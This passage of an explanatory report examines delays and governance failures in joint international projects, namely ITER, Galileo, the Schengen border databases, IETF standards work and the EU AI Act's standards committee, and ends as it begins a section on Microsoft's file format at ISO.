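The partners must cooperate even to dispose of the station. It is so large that if it were left to fall on its own, pieces could land on inhabited areas. NASA had planned to use Russian cargo ships to bring it down, but in June 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a special vehicle for up to $843 million. The plan then was to operate the station until 2030 and steer it into a remote part of the ocean in early 2031. Russia had promised to stay only until 2028, so the other partners might have to run the station for at least two years without the country that owns its main engines.

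## What auditors found in ITER, Galileo and Europe's border databases

Most of the space station's cost figures came from auditors, who can demand contracts and internal papers that partners would rather keep private. Official reviewers have also examined three large joint systems in Europe: the ITER fusion reactor, the European Union's satellite navigation system Galileo, and the second version of the Schengen Information System. All three ran years late and far over their original budgets. Galileo and the Schengen database eventually worked, but ITER has not yet operated.

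### What an audit can see

An audit can show who signed which contract, when managers learned of a delay and how often they changed an estimate. The inquiry into ELDO's last rocket had access to this kind of information, so it could blame missing specifications as well as faulty wiring.

Financial auditors check only whether the accounts are right, so a badly late project can still pass its audit. ITER's Financial Audit Board, which has one auditor from each of the seven members, concluded in April 2025 that the 2024 accounts presented the organisation's finances fairly, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report*. In 2024, ITER's managers also proposed a schedule that delayed its main fusion experiments by four years. ITER's council appoints a separate management assessor every two years to judge how well managers run the project.

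Auditors tend to choose expensive or troubled projects, so their reports can't show how often joint projects fail. They also rarely examine successful projects run under the same rules, so an auditor may blame a project's delay on a slow committee when a project that finished on time had an equally slow one.

Reviewers also depend on the people they review for information. Le Den, Adamsen and colleagues (2018), in *The European Contribution to ITER*, evaluated the EU agency that supplies Europe's share of the reactor. Much of the literature they consulted came from that agency. They also interviewed 34 people, and about 27 of the agency's 60 board members and 8 of its 22 industrial liaison officers answered their survey. They considered the agency's data reliable because the European Court of Auditors regularly audits the agency.

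### Seven members and one machine

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel chamber in which magnets hold gas hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse. Its designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the founding agreement in 2006. The EU, as host, contributes 45.46% of the construction resources and the others contribute 9.09% each, mostly in kind.

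Each ITER member has a domestic agency with its own staff and budget. The ITER Organization, the central office in France, specifies a component and signs an arrangement with an agency. The agency then hires manufacturers and delivers the component for the central office to install. The members have agreed a value for each package of work in ITER units of account, each worth $1,000 in January 1989 and €2,082 in 2024. The agency earns this value as credit when it reaches milestones, whatever the work costs it.

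ITER's members divide the work very finely. Each of the ring's nine modules combines a section of the steel vessel, a heat shield and two magnet coils. Europe and South Korea make the vessel sections, while Europe and Japan made the coils. Japan, Europe and Russia make parts for the system that removes heat and waste from the bottom of the chamber, and a Chinese consortium assembles them and ships them to France. ITER's director-general describes these arrangements as both an industrial achievement and a burden (Barabaschi, 2025, *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*). Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of one superconducting wire that the magnets needed. Nine suppliers in six members' territories made almost 700 tonnes of it in about eight years.

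This division causes problems when somebody changes the design. In an invented example, engineers at the central office discover that a cooling pipe has to pass through a vessel section five centimetres to the left of where it was planned. The domestic agency has already ordered the section, and the manufacturer wants €3 million and four more months to change it. The agency would earn no extra credits for the change, so it disputes the need for it. The central office receives most contributions as components, so it has little cash to settle the dispute. Meanwhile, the heat shield's maker, in another country, doesn't know where to leave the hole for the pipe, and all seven members pay for assembly workers who are waiting in France.

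Everyone in this example behaves reasonably. The delay arises because one office decides on the change and another has to pay for it. The European Commission's *Mid-term progress report* (2019) describes much the same problem at ITER. It identifies immature designs, and the frequent changes that followed, as a key cause of delays and extra costs. Some components were expected up to 45 months later than planned in the 2010 schedule.

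In-kind contributions do not always have this effect. Partners supplied most of the space station and of CERN's detectors in kind, and both work. But NASA had a large budget and thousands of its own engineers, and its chairs could decide when a joint board could not agree. ITER's central office had more design authority than ELDO's secretariat because it wrote the specifications, but it lacked the money to enforce its decisions.

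### The review of 2013

A firm headed by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, carried out ITER's third management assessment. He worked with Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former US deputy energy secretary. They warned that the project was "in a malaise" and could drift out of control. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that they called the leadership "weak" and lacking in urgency, and criticised the project for having no usable schedule. The official completion date was still 2019, but people in the project widely accepted that 2023 was more realistic.

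Madia's team made 11 recommendations, including replacing the director-general sooner, employing fewer senior managers, strengthening systems engineering, writing a realistic schedule and building a culture of nuclear safety. The team also criticised relations between the centre and the members, saying the central staff had not yet recognised that their own success depended on the domestic agencies' success. The assessors told the council to act like a board of directors and take action.

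The council had already received much of this advice in a 2011 management review by an Indian team, but little had changed. This time, the council met in special session in February 2014 and unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, as Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) reports. Robert Iotti, the American who had just become chair, said the council's attitude had changed.

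Outside pressure may have helped to change it. The New Yorker published the leaked summary of Madia's report. At a hearing in April, Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to remove the $150 million that the US government had requested for ITER. The council had already approved the reforms, so her threat cannot explain the vote, but it gave the council a reason to carry them out.

National bias probably does not explain the findings. All three assessors were American, and American politicians were then the project's loudest critics, but the Indian team had reached many of the same conclusions two years earlier.

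The members' original bargain also shaped who ran the project. Japan received the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor, and the partners then let it name the second, Osamu Motojima. Motojima said that he could not always appoint the best-qualified person regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always had that power but had not always resisted political pressure. On either account, the members were applying something like fair return to jobs as well as contracts.

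### The reforms of 2015 and what they missed

The council appointed a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, in March 2015. He froze designs, tightened control of cost and schedule, and set up a reserve fund to pay for late changes to specifications. The fund addressed the cooling pipe problem, since the office that ordered a change could now help pay for it. In 2016 the members also revised the division of work, moving two vessel sections from Europe to South Korea, which left Europe with five and Korea with four (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026).

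In November 2016 ITER's council endorsed a new baseline that scheduled first plasma, the machine's first test with hot gas, for 2025. Independent reviewers had confirmed that this was the earliest technically feasible date. The plan therefore had no allowance for anything going wrong, which the Commission called unusual for such a large project.

By the end of 2017 Europe had met every ITER milestone then due, and the project had finished half of the construction work needed for first plasma. But the milestones measured only whether work was finished, so a part could meet its milestone and still not fit.

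Some of ITER's largest parts did not fit because welding had pulled the vessel sections out of shape, leaving mismatches of up to two centimetres along the edges where they had to join, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The vessel's heat shields also leaked because chlorine left over from manufacturing had cracked their cooling pipes. Workers removed about 11 kilometres of pipe from the shields and ground off a tonne of silver coating. They finished the shields in July 2026 and the last vessel section in September (ITER Organization, *Tokamak assembly*, 2026).

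The council's chair blamed the failure of the 2016 baseline on these defects, the pandemic, slow manufacture of first-of-a-kind components, and difficulties in assembly. Better governance would not have removed all these causes, since a single company can also produce warped steel plates. Governance matters more to how people responded to the defects, and France's nuclear regulator documented that response in detail.

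### How the regulator stopped the welding

ITER is both an intergovernmental organisation and a licensed nuclear operator under French law. It will hold large amounts of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and its neutrons will make the machine radioactive. The French government authorised the installation by decree in 2012. A year later the regulator, then called ASN, set "hold points", stages of construction that ITER may not begin until the regulator has accepted its safety evidence. The space station has no comparable regulator, so when NASA and Roscosmos disagreed about how large an air leak would be too dangerous, no outside body could settle the matter.

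In February 2021, ITER applied to the French nuclear regulator, ASN, to begin assembling the reactor inside its outer casing. ASN had a year to reply. On 25 January 2022 its president, Bernard Doroszczuk, wrote to ITER's director-general that the conditions were not met and assembly could not begin. ASN (2022) gave three groups of reasons.

ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than engineers had designed the installation to handle. ITER's radiation maps did not show that workers in neighbouring rooms would be safe, and its engineers had not finished designing the shielding.

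A second group of problems concerned weight. Heavier shielding increases the load on the concrete slab under the reactor, and ITER's calculations for the slab left out recent and upcoming design changes. They also left out damage already observed, including places where the slab had lifted off its earthquake bearings. ASN had allowed ITER to pour that concrete in 2014 on condition that it later prove the slab could carry the load.

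Finally, the first two vessel sections were the wrong shape, and ASN could not be sure that the planned welding and inspection methods would work on them. It asked ITER to avoid any work on those sections that would be hard to reverse, and to hold a thorough design review with outside experts before applying again.

ITER's own account was milder. Its head of safety, Gilles Perrier, described hold points as a customary part of licensing and the defects as limited. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, explained that the restriction applied to welding the first two sections together, which ITER considered irreversible. He said it had not yet affected the schedule and that ITER hoped to provide key answers within a few months.

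ITER then lowered the first completed module into the reactor pit in May 2022. At the end of that year it announced that the defects would need repairs and cause further delay. In July 2023 its engineers lifted the module out and took it apart. ASN wrote in its report on 2022 that inspections had revealed a lack of safety culture in the way ITER handled some manufacturing defects, including the misshapen sections.

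ITER had already measured the misshapen edges itself. The regulator's contribution was to refuse ITER's plan to adjust the welding robots and carry on. If ITER had welded the sections before changing its mind, the repair would have required cutting open the vessel that contains the radioactive material. Because the sections had not yet been welded, the crew only had to reverse a lift.

The delay caused by the regulator is harder to estimate. The leaking heat shields would have forced ITER to dismantle the module even if ASN had not objected. Perrier's statement that the hold had caused no delay came after only a month. The repairs took three years, but most of that time would probably have been necessary anyway. The radiation and slab questions did require extra work, but nobody has published a separate estimate of the delay they added.

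ASN could refuse because ITER's members neither appoint ASN's president nor vote on its decisions, and because it had its own experts and ITER legally needed its approval. It still had some interest in the project, since France hosts the reactor and pays a fifth of the European share. The letter is better evidence of ASN's independence than the formal rules are, because it set back a project that the French government wanted.

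ITER's relations with its regulator, now called ASNR, have since changed. ITER told ASNR that it could not yet produce a conclusive safety case for the machine's whole life, and proposed to prove safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase as evidence for the next. In April 2026 ASNR also agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules derived from fission reactors (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026).

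The case for regulatory capture looks weak by Carpenter and Moss's tests, even though ITER asked for the exemption itself. The old rules fitted a tokamak badly because the main loads on its vessel are magnetic, whereas the main load on a fission reactor's vessel is pressure. ITER's vessel remains under full nuclear safety oversight, and ASNR has kept criticising the project. In its report on 2025, ASNR found that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety work and was paying too little attention to the combined effect of its many design changes. ITER must still obtain permission before it welds the vessel. It submitted the evidence on radiation and the slab first and planned to submit the evidence on the vessel in 2026.

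### ITER's cost and schedule in late 2026

On 25 and 26 November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of ITER's nine tokamak modules into the pit, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the work is about six months ahead of schedule and that the last two modules are due by the second quarter of 2027. The schedule is Baseline 2024, whose overall approach the ITER council endorsed in November 2024.

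| | Before 2016 | 2016 baseline | Baseline 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma | Originally 2018 | 2025 | Dropped; research operation starts in 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of fusion with tritium | | 2035 | 2039 |
| Ten times more fusion power than heating power | | | 2044 |

Under its original plan, ITER should have produced plasma eight years ago, but its performance has recently improved. Barabaschi reports that in 2024 and 2025 ITER completed all the work it had planned and got about €1.10 worth of planned work for each €1 it spent. A module took 18 months to assemble and install in 2021, while one of the two that his team installed in early 2025 took 6.5 months. ITER's members and their domestic agencies had not changed, which suggests that its managers could achieve a good deal within the original structure. However, managers also find it easier to keep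 to a schedule they wrote recently, when they already knew about the defects.

Nobody can calculate ITER's total cost exactly, because the members contribute mostly components and each calculates its contribution in its own currency and by its own methods. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, gives €22 billion for the whole project, but in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, a rise of €4.2 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). The two figures must count different things. If every member's costs matched Europe's in proportion to its share, the total would be about €57 billion. The US Department of Energy's 2014 estimates, $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion for a 9.1% share, would similarly imply $43 billion to $71 billion. Both calculations are crude, since a coil may cost far more to make in one country than in another.

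The Court also doubted whether the EU could finance its commitments. The council has approved spending plans only to the end of 2028, and even those needed the consent of national governments.

### Galileo's failed concession

Galileo's central problem was who would pay. In the early 2000s the EU planned for a group of private companies to build and run the satellite system under a concession and earn money from its users. The companies would cover two thirds of the €2.1 billion needed to launch the full set of satellites, and taxpayers would cover the rest. The system, Europe's equivalent of the American GPS, was due by 2008.

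The Commission and ESA created the Galileo Joint Undertaking to supervise the technical work and choose the companies. Two consortia competed, and in 2005 the Joint Undertaking let them merge their bids. The merged group of eight large firms then negotiated the concession without a rival. The firms were reluctant to take responsibility for satellites that others had designed, or to rely on customers paying for a signal when GPS was free. They also quarrelled over their shares of the work. In June 2007 the EU's transport ministers abandoned the concession.

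The European Court of Auditors' report on the failure, *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009), concluded that the Commission had prepared the partnership poorly and left the Joint Undertaking to negotiate an unrealistic deal. The Joint Undertaking also had an incomplete budget and too little authority over the technical work. Governments had different ideas of what Galileo was for. They intervened on behalf of their national industries and held up decisions, and their compromises caused further delays and overruns. The development phase ran about five years late, and its cost rose from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion.

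Several governments each tried to steer the programme towards their own firms, but none succeeded. The result was closer to delay than to capture by any one government, though the motive was the same.

To fix Galileo, the EU gave up on private funding and budgeted €3.4 billion of public money for 2007 to 2013. The Commission took charge, and ESA bought the satellites and ground equipment on its behalf. The member states still wanted work for their industries, so a 2008 regulation spread the contracts through competition. It divided them into six packages, let no company lead more than two, and required the leading firms to subcontract at least 40% of the value to outside companies. In 2010 OHB, a medium-sized German firm, won the first large satellite order against a much bigger competitor.

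Galileo opened its first services in December 2016, eight years after the original date, and billions of phones can now use its signals. Under public funding, a rocket still left two satellites in the wrong orbit in 2014, and the navigation service failed for nearly a week in July 2019. Galileo is a cleaner comparison than CERN and ELDO because the countries, the industry and the basic design stayed largely the same before and after 2007, while the payer and the manager changed. The change of payer may have mattered more, because it ended a negotiation that could not succeed.

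### A database that had to work everywhere

The Schengen Information System has a central database, which police and border guards search through a separate national system in each country. The original version had room for only 18 countries. In 2001 governments decided to replace it, mainly because ten more countries were about to join the EU. They also wanted the new version to hold photographs and fingerprints.

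The Commission expected to deliver SIS II, the second version of the Schengen Information System, by the end of 2006 for €23 million. It delivered the system in April 2013 for €189 million, and the national systems brought the total above €500 million. The European Court of Auditors explained the overrun in *Lessons from the European Commission's development of the second generation Schengen Information System* (2014).

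The Court found that the deadline came from the political timetable for enlarging the EU, and that nobody had first analysed how long the work would take. Governments were still deciding what the system should do while the contractor was building it. Each new requirement added to central spending and could force every country to change its own system. The countries that asked for a feature shared these expenses with the others, so they had little reason to ask for less. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's concept of an external cost.

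In the early years, the Commission also had too few staff with the right expertise to control its contractor well. It struggled to judge whether the software was good or whether the price for extra work was fair. Tests in late 2008, two years after the system should have been running, showed serious faults.

By then the original reason for hurrying no longer applied, because Portugal had adapted the old system so that new members could use it. Nine countries connected in 2007. Some governments argued for abandoning SIS II and upgrading the old system instead. According to the Court, the Commission did not fully reassess whether SIS II was still worth its rising cost.

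Three changes rescued SIS II. From 2009, national experts sat with the Commission on a small management board, so the countries that set the requirements had to deal with the consequences. The Commission strengthened its team and its control of the contract. Finally, ministers required the project to pass two formal tests and kept an upgrade of the old system ready in case it failed. That fallback gave them a believable threat to leave, which ITER's members lack because their reactor is already half built. SIS II passed the first test in early 2010 and the second in May 2012. The Court judged that the Commission had managed this later phase better and had learned from its mistakes.

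A database can be in operation and still contain bad data. In a 2019 report on border systems, the Court noted that monthly automatic checks of SIS II produced about 3 million warnings of possible errors among some 82 million records. The countries that had entered the records were responsible for correcting them.

### The Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps. It records when travellers from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area, along with their fingerprints and a facial image. The EU adopted the law in 2017 and first aimed to start in 2020. The project was late, partly because contractors delivered late and partly because countries were slow to equip airports, ports and road crossings. This happened even though a permanent agency, eu-LISA, by then ran the large border databases, which should have solved the shortage of expertise that had hurt SIS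 II.

The law made the second problem worse by requiring all 29 participating countries to start at the same time, so any one of them could delay the start by falling behind. If each country had a 95% chance of being ready on a given day, independently of the others, there would be only a 23% chance that all of them were ready. In 2024 France, Germany and the Netherlands, which together handled about 40% of the travellers concerned, said they were not ready, and the Commission abandoned a start planned for November.

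In 2025 the EU changed the law so that countries could introduce the system gradually over 180 days, which let slower countries join late without holding back the rest. The system began operating on 12 October 2025, with full use due by 10 April 2026. But during the transition, border guards had to keep stamping passports, and the new database could not reliably show who had overstayed.

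## How standards committees work, measured from their own records

EU law required governments to adopt the Entry/Exit System, but most standards bodies can't require anyone to adopt their standards. They publish a specification, and companies follow it if they expect their customers and rivals to follow it too. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also publishes its drafts and email discussions, which show who took part in each committee and how long the members took to agree. Researchers can use these records to test whether commercial interests slow a committee down.

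### How a proposal becomes an internet standard

Anyone can take part in the IETF, as an individual rather than as a delegate of a country or company. Its first meeting, in 1986, had 21 attendees, and a typical meeting in 2001 had more than 2,000 (Simcoe 2006, *Delay and de jure standardization*).

Work begins when participants identify a problem and ask to form a working group, a committee with a defined technical task. A steering group of about twenty people, mostly long-time participants, must approve the group, which prevents two groups from writing rival standards for the same thing. Anyone can then post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, in a public archive. Participants discuss it by email and at three IETF meetings a year. A draft expires after six months unless revised.

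The working group's chair decides when the group has reached "rough consensus". The IETF doesn't define the term exactly, but in practice it means support from well over 51% of active participants. Suppose 40 engineers discuss a format for video calls. Thirty-three support it, five have no opinion, and two object that it will drain phone batteries. The chair should make sure the group has addressed the battery problem, but doesn't have to wait for both objectors to agree.

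After a last call for comments within the group, the chair sends the draft to the steering group, which asks the whole IETF for comments and may send the draft back. If the steering group approves it, the IETF publishes it as a Request for Comments (RFC), the name for all its numbered documents. A new protocol starts as a Proposed Standard, and its later promotion depends on "running code". In the period Simcoe studied, a protocol could move up a rank only after at least two independent programs had implemented it and worked with each other.

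### National votes and the defeat of OSI

Other international standards bodies give the vote to countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, its national standards body. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, governments hold the votes, although companies can join the technical work. Under the ITU's procedure for recommendations that affect regulation, one government can block approval at the final meeting. An engineer who objects to a draft at ISO or the ITU has to persuade a national delegation, rather than writing directly to a mailing list as at the IETF.

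Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) and TCP/IP were competing sets of standards for how computers communicate. ISO began work on OSI in 1977 and meant it to become the official set of network standards. Many governments backed it, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that supported it. Meanwhile, researchers paid by the US military had developed TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. TCP/IP became the standard in practice during the early 1990s, and the US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

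In 1992 the IETF's senior architecture board proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on an OSI design. Participants revolted, the board withdrew the proposal, and the IETF moved the final decision on standards from the board to the steering group.

TCP/IP had military funding, a working network, and code that came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, so its success over OSI isn't enough to show that open participation works better than national voting. The OSI committees had to satisfy telephone companies and computer makers that wanted different designs. They often included both designs as options, so two products could follow the standard and still fail to connect. This problem did come from governance, since adding an option is an easy way to win a vote. Some of the official work survived. Web browsers still check the identity of websites with a certificate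 format that the ITU developed for its directory standards.

### Simcoe's study of 1993 to 2003

A better test compares committees within one organisation. Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that had been revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became Proposed Standards, 553 became non-binding documents, 933 expired, and 62 were unfinished when he stopped following them in 2008. Standards took 774 days on average, a little over two years. The average rose from 490 days for those first submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those first submitted in 2001.

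As the internet became commercial over the same period, the share of IETF participants with company affiliations rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. Simcoe's model predicts that standards committees take longer when members gain more from winning. To test this, he estimated how much money was at stake in each working group from the share of email addresses on its mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations in the year before an author submitted a draft. He called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

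Groups with many company participants might also be slow because their technology is complicated or their chairs are busy. Simcoe therefore compared the IETF's standards with its non-binding documents, which describe experiments or give advice. Both kinds often come from the same groups and go through the same review, but the IETF does not endorse the non-binding documents, so companies have little reason to fight over them. A slow chair should delay both kinds, while a commercial fight should delay only the standards.

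Two invented groups illustrate his main estimate. In the first, 60% of the organisations are companies, and standards take 640 days and non-binding documents 600, a gap of 40 days. In the second, 80% are companies, and standards take 730 days and non-binding documents 534, a gap of 196 days. The second group has 20 percentage points more companies and a gap 156 days longer, or 7.8 days per point.

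Simcoe estimated this figure in several ways. The table also shows separately how much slower the standards themselves became, based on his published coefficients. The last two columns show the estimates multiplied by 30, because the company share grew by about 30 points.

| Comparison | Growth in the gap, days per point | Slowdown of standards alone, days per point | Gap over 30 points | Slowdown of standards over 30 points |
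|---|---|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 4.5 | 7.7 months | 4.4 months |
| Only documents with similar features | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 months | 6.0 months |
| Allowing for drafts that changed category | 12.3 | 5.9 | 12.1 months | 5.8 months |
| Standards only | not applicable | 4.2 | not applicable | 4.1 months |

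Simcoe's headline result, about eight months of extra deliberation, comes from the first row, but standards themselves became only four to six months slower in every row. The rest of the gap in the first row appears because company-heavy groups finished non-binding documents sooner. Simcoe assumes that standards would have sped up in the same way if nobody had fought over them. If they would not have, four to six months is the better estimate. The estimates are also quite uncertain, since the data are compatible with about 4 to 11.5 days for the 7.8-day figure and about 1 to 24 days for the 12.3-day figure.

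The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were launching new products, and weak or absent in some other areas. It grew over the decade. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit organisation had a gap about five months wider than others. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to offer in a compromise, since they can't trade patent licences or votes in other committees. But when he compared documents from the same working group, the difference shrank to three months and could have been due to chance.

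In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, Simcoe also concludes that conflicts over who would gain from commercialisation slowed the IETF down. The figure of 7.8 days per percentage point comes from the June 2010 manuscript; the abstract of the published version gives no such figure.

### Whether companies caused the delay

Simcoe argues that the link is causal. His design rules out many other explanations, but it assumes that only commercial stakes slow standards without also slowing non-binding documents. Compatibility checks may do the same. A new standard mustn't break products already in use, and groups with more companies probably have more such products to consider. Non-binding documents don't carry this risk. Engineers carefully checking for compatibility problems would therefore produce the same pattern as engineers fighting for their employers.

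Documents also change category. One proposal for finding the names of devices on a local network went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it as a non-binding document. Disputes like this make non-binding documents look slow and hide some of the effect. Simcoe allowed for this by looking in the first draft for words such as "must" and "shall", which suggest that the authors wanted a standard. The 12.3-day figure comes from this method, but first drafts with precise rules may also attract more technical objections.

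The main estimates leave out the 933 expired drafts, more than a third of the sample, because nobody knows which category they would have ended up in. Another model that includes them gives a result in the same direction. The evidence that commercial stakes slowed the IETF is therefore fairly strong, though the exact length of the delay is uncertain.

The study doesn't show that the delay was wasteful. Simcoe did not measure what it cost internet users, and in earlier drafts of the paper he found that other documents cited standards that took longer more often. Either the extra debate improved those standards, or people argue longest over the standards that matter most. He also suggests that the IETF managed a very difficult transition successfully, since the internet grew enormously in those years.

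### Who writes standards and who pays

Most people who write internet standards receive a salary only from their employers. Staff of equipment makers such as Cisco, Huawei and Ericsson write many of the recent ones. Meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit that earns most of its money from the .org domain, cover the IETF's running costs. A company can therefore gain influence by paying more engineers to do the work, even though there are no votes to buy. But specialists build different parts of the internet's architecture, as Simcoe (2013) showed using data from the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium. This division makes it easier to adapt one part without redesigning the rest.

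The best-known evidence on bodies with national voting comes from *The New Global Rulers* (2011), for which the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms in the United States and Western Europe. They found that expertise and money did not guarantee influence at ISO and its electrical counterpart. Firms also needed to hear about a proposal early and have a national body that could represent them effectively. European firms, which mostly deal with one central standards body per country, did better than American firms, whose system has hundreds of competing organisations.

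These answers record firms' perceptions of their own influence. A firm that lost an argument for good technical reasons might still complain that it had been heard too late. Even so, the survey identifies a source of power that counting committee members would miss.

### The committee behind the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff, but leaves many details to technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but would have to prove that it does.

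CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, created JTC 21, a joint committee for AI, in June 2021. Experts draft the text in working groups, outsiders can comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended the Act, partly because the standards were missing. They postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others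 are still in development.

The original deadline left 23 months to write the standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) gives the average time for a European standard as six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. JTC 21's first standard took 41 months from the request, so it missed the Commission's deadline but was faster than the European average. If the others take six years, they will arrive in May 2029, nine months after the last postponed rules take effect.

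The Commission also requested the standards more than a year before the EU published the final Act, and revised the request in 2025. Governments made a similar mistake with the Schengen Information System. The subject is also unusually hard to standardize. Engineers can test whether a toy burns, but no measurement can determine what counts as an "acceptable" level of risk to people's fundamental rights, which the Act requires.

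The delay hurt some companies too. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. According to the interviews, companies were expected to have about six months to apply the standards but needed at least twelve. They also complained of unequal influence over the drafts.

### The charge of industry dominance

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for people who said they belonged to the committee, and found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

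| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group counted corporations and consultancies together and concluded that industry held 55% of the places. Almost a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies and send people through each. One unnamed expert described a meeting where seven people from seven countries made the same point, and all seven had the same manager.

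European Commission officials first told the campaigners that industry supplied most of the participants, and that this suited highly technical work. In February 2026 the Commission gave a different answer to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The Commission did not say how many people had answered, and it holds no official figures.

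The two counts may be compatible. If the 24 consultants count as independent experts, only 38% of the campaigners' sample represents corporations, and the other 62% fits the Commission's description. The campaigners would reply that consultants don't have to disclose their clients. Both counts could also be unrepresentative, since CEN-CENELEC (2025) put the number of experts at over 1,000, about seven times the campaigners' sample.

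On either count, JTC 21 looks less commercial than the average IETF working group Simcoe studied, where 73% of the organisations were companies. But Simcoe counted organisations on a mailing list, and neither a mailing list nor a headcount shows who wrote the text. Companies that already have an internal policy on AI risk can offer it as a first draft, and others then have to argue for changes.

CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, an online discussion group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates that newsletter, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which tells readers to ask their national standards body for details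 of the drafts, because these are confidential. JTC 21's chair has been more open about the problem. In *Generative AI and international standardization*, Hallensleben (2025) argues that standards get their legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone with a stake, but concedes that both have limits in practice.

The EU helps pay for balanced representation on standards committees. Across all subjects, not only AI, it gives about €1.37 million a year to the consumers' representatives, €833,000 to environmental groups, €366,000 to the trade unions and €1.65 million to small businesses. The small businesses' organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

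By Carpenter and Moss's tests, the campaigners have shown that large companies have a motive and an opportunity to capture the committee, but not that those companies caused a standard to move away from the Act's purpose. There is some evidence that outside control works. The Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found gaps. It also rejected an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality management rules, because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk. Accepting the standard would have saved money for companies that already followed it.

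Outsiders can check little more than this. Simcoe could study the IETF because anyone can read its drafts and see who wrote to its mailing lists. At JTC 21, the official platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission opposes applying its expert-group rules there, arguing that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that understand the technology. Requiring the names of experts' employers to be published would not exclude anyone, but the Commission says it would first have to assess how this would affect CEN and CENELEC's business, which includes selling standards.

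The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

None of these standards covers general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for them. It points developers of these models to a code of practice instead. Following the code does not give a company the same presumption that it complies with the law.

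## Cases in which a standards or internet body was captured

The evidence about the EU's AI standards committee does not prove capture. In a few older disputes, leaked documents, formal appeals and court files show more of what each party did. One dispute involved a file format, another a random-number generator, and a third a registry of internet addresses. In a fourth, companies asked the IETF to weaken an encryption standard, and it refused.

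### Microsoft's file format at ISO

Office Open XML is the format Word, Excel and PowerPoint use to save documents. Governments had begun to ask for formats that no single company controlled, and ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006. ISO approval of Office Open XML would help Microsoft keep those governments as customers.

Microsoft took its Office Open XML format to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO's "fast track". The fast track starts from a finished text, so national bodies skip the usual years of drafting. In this case they had 30 days to report conflicts with existing standards and five months to vote on about 6,000 pages. Google (2007), a competitor of Microsoft, complained that this was too little time and that the format relied on undocumented features.

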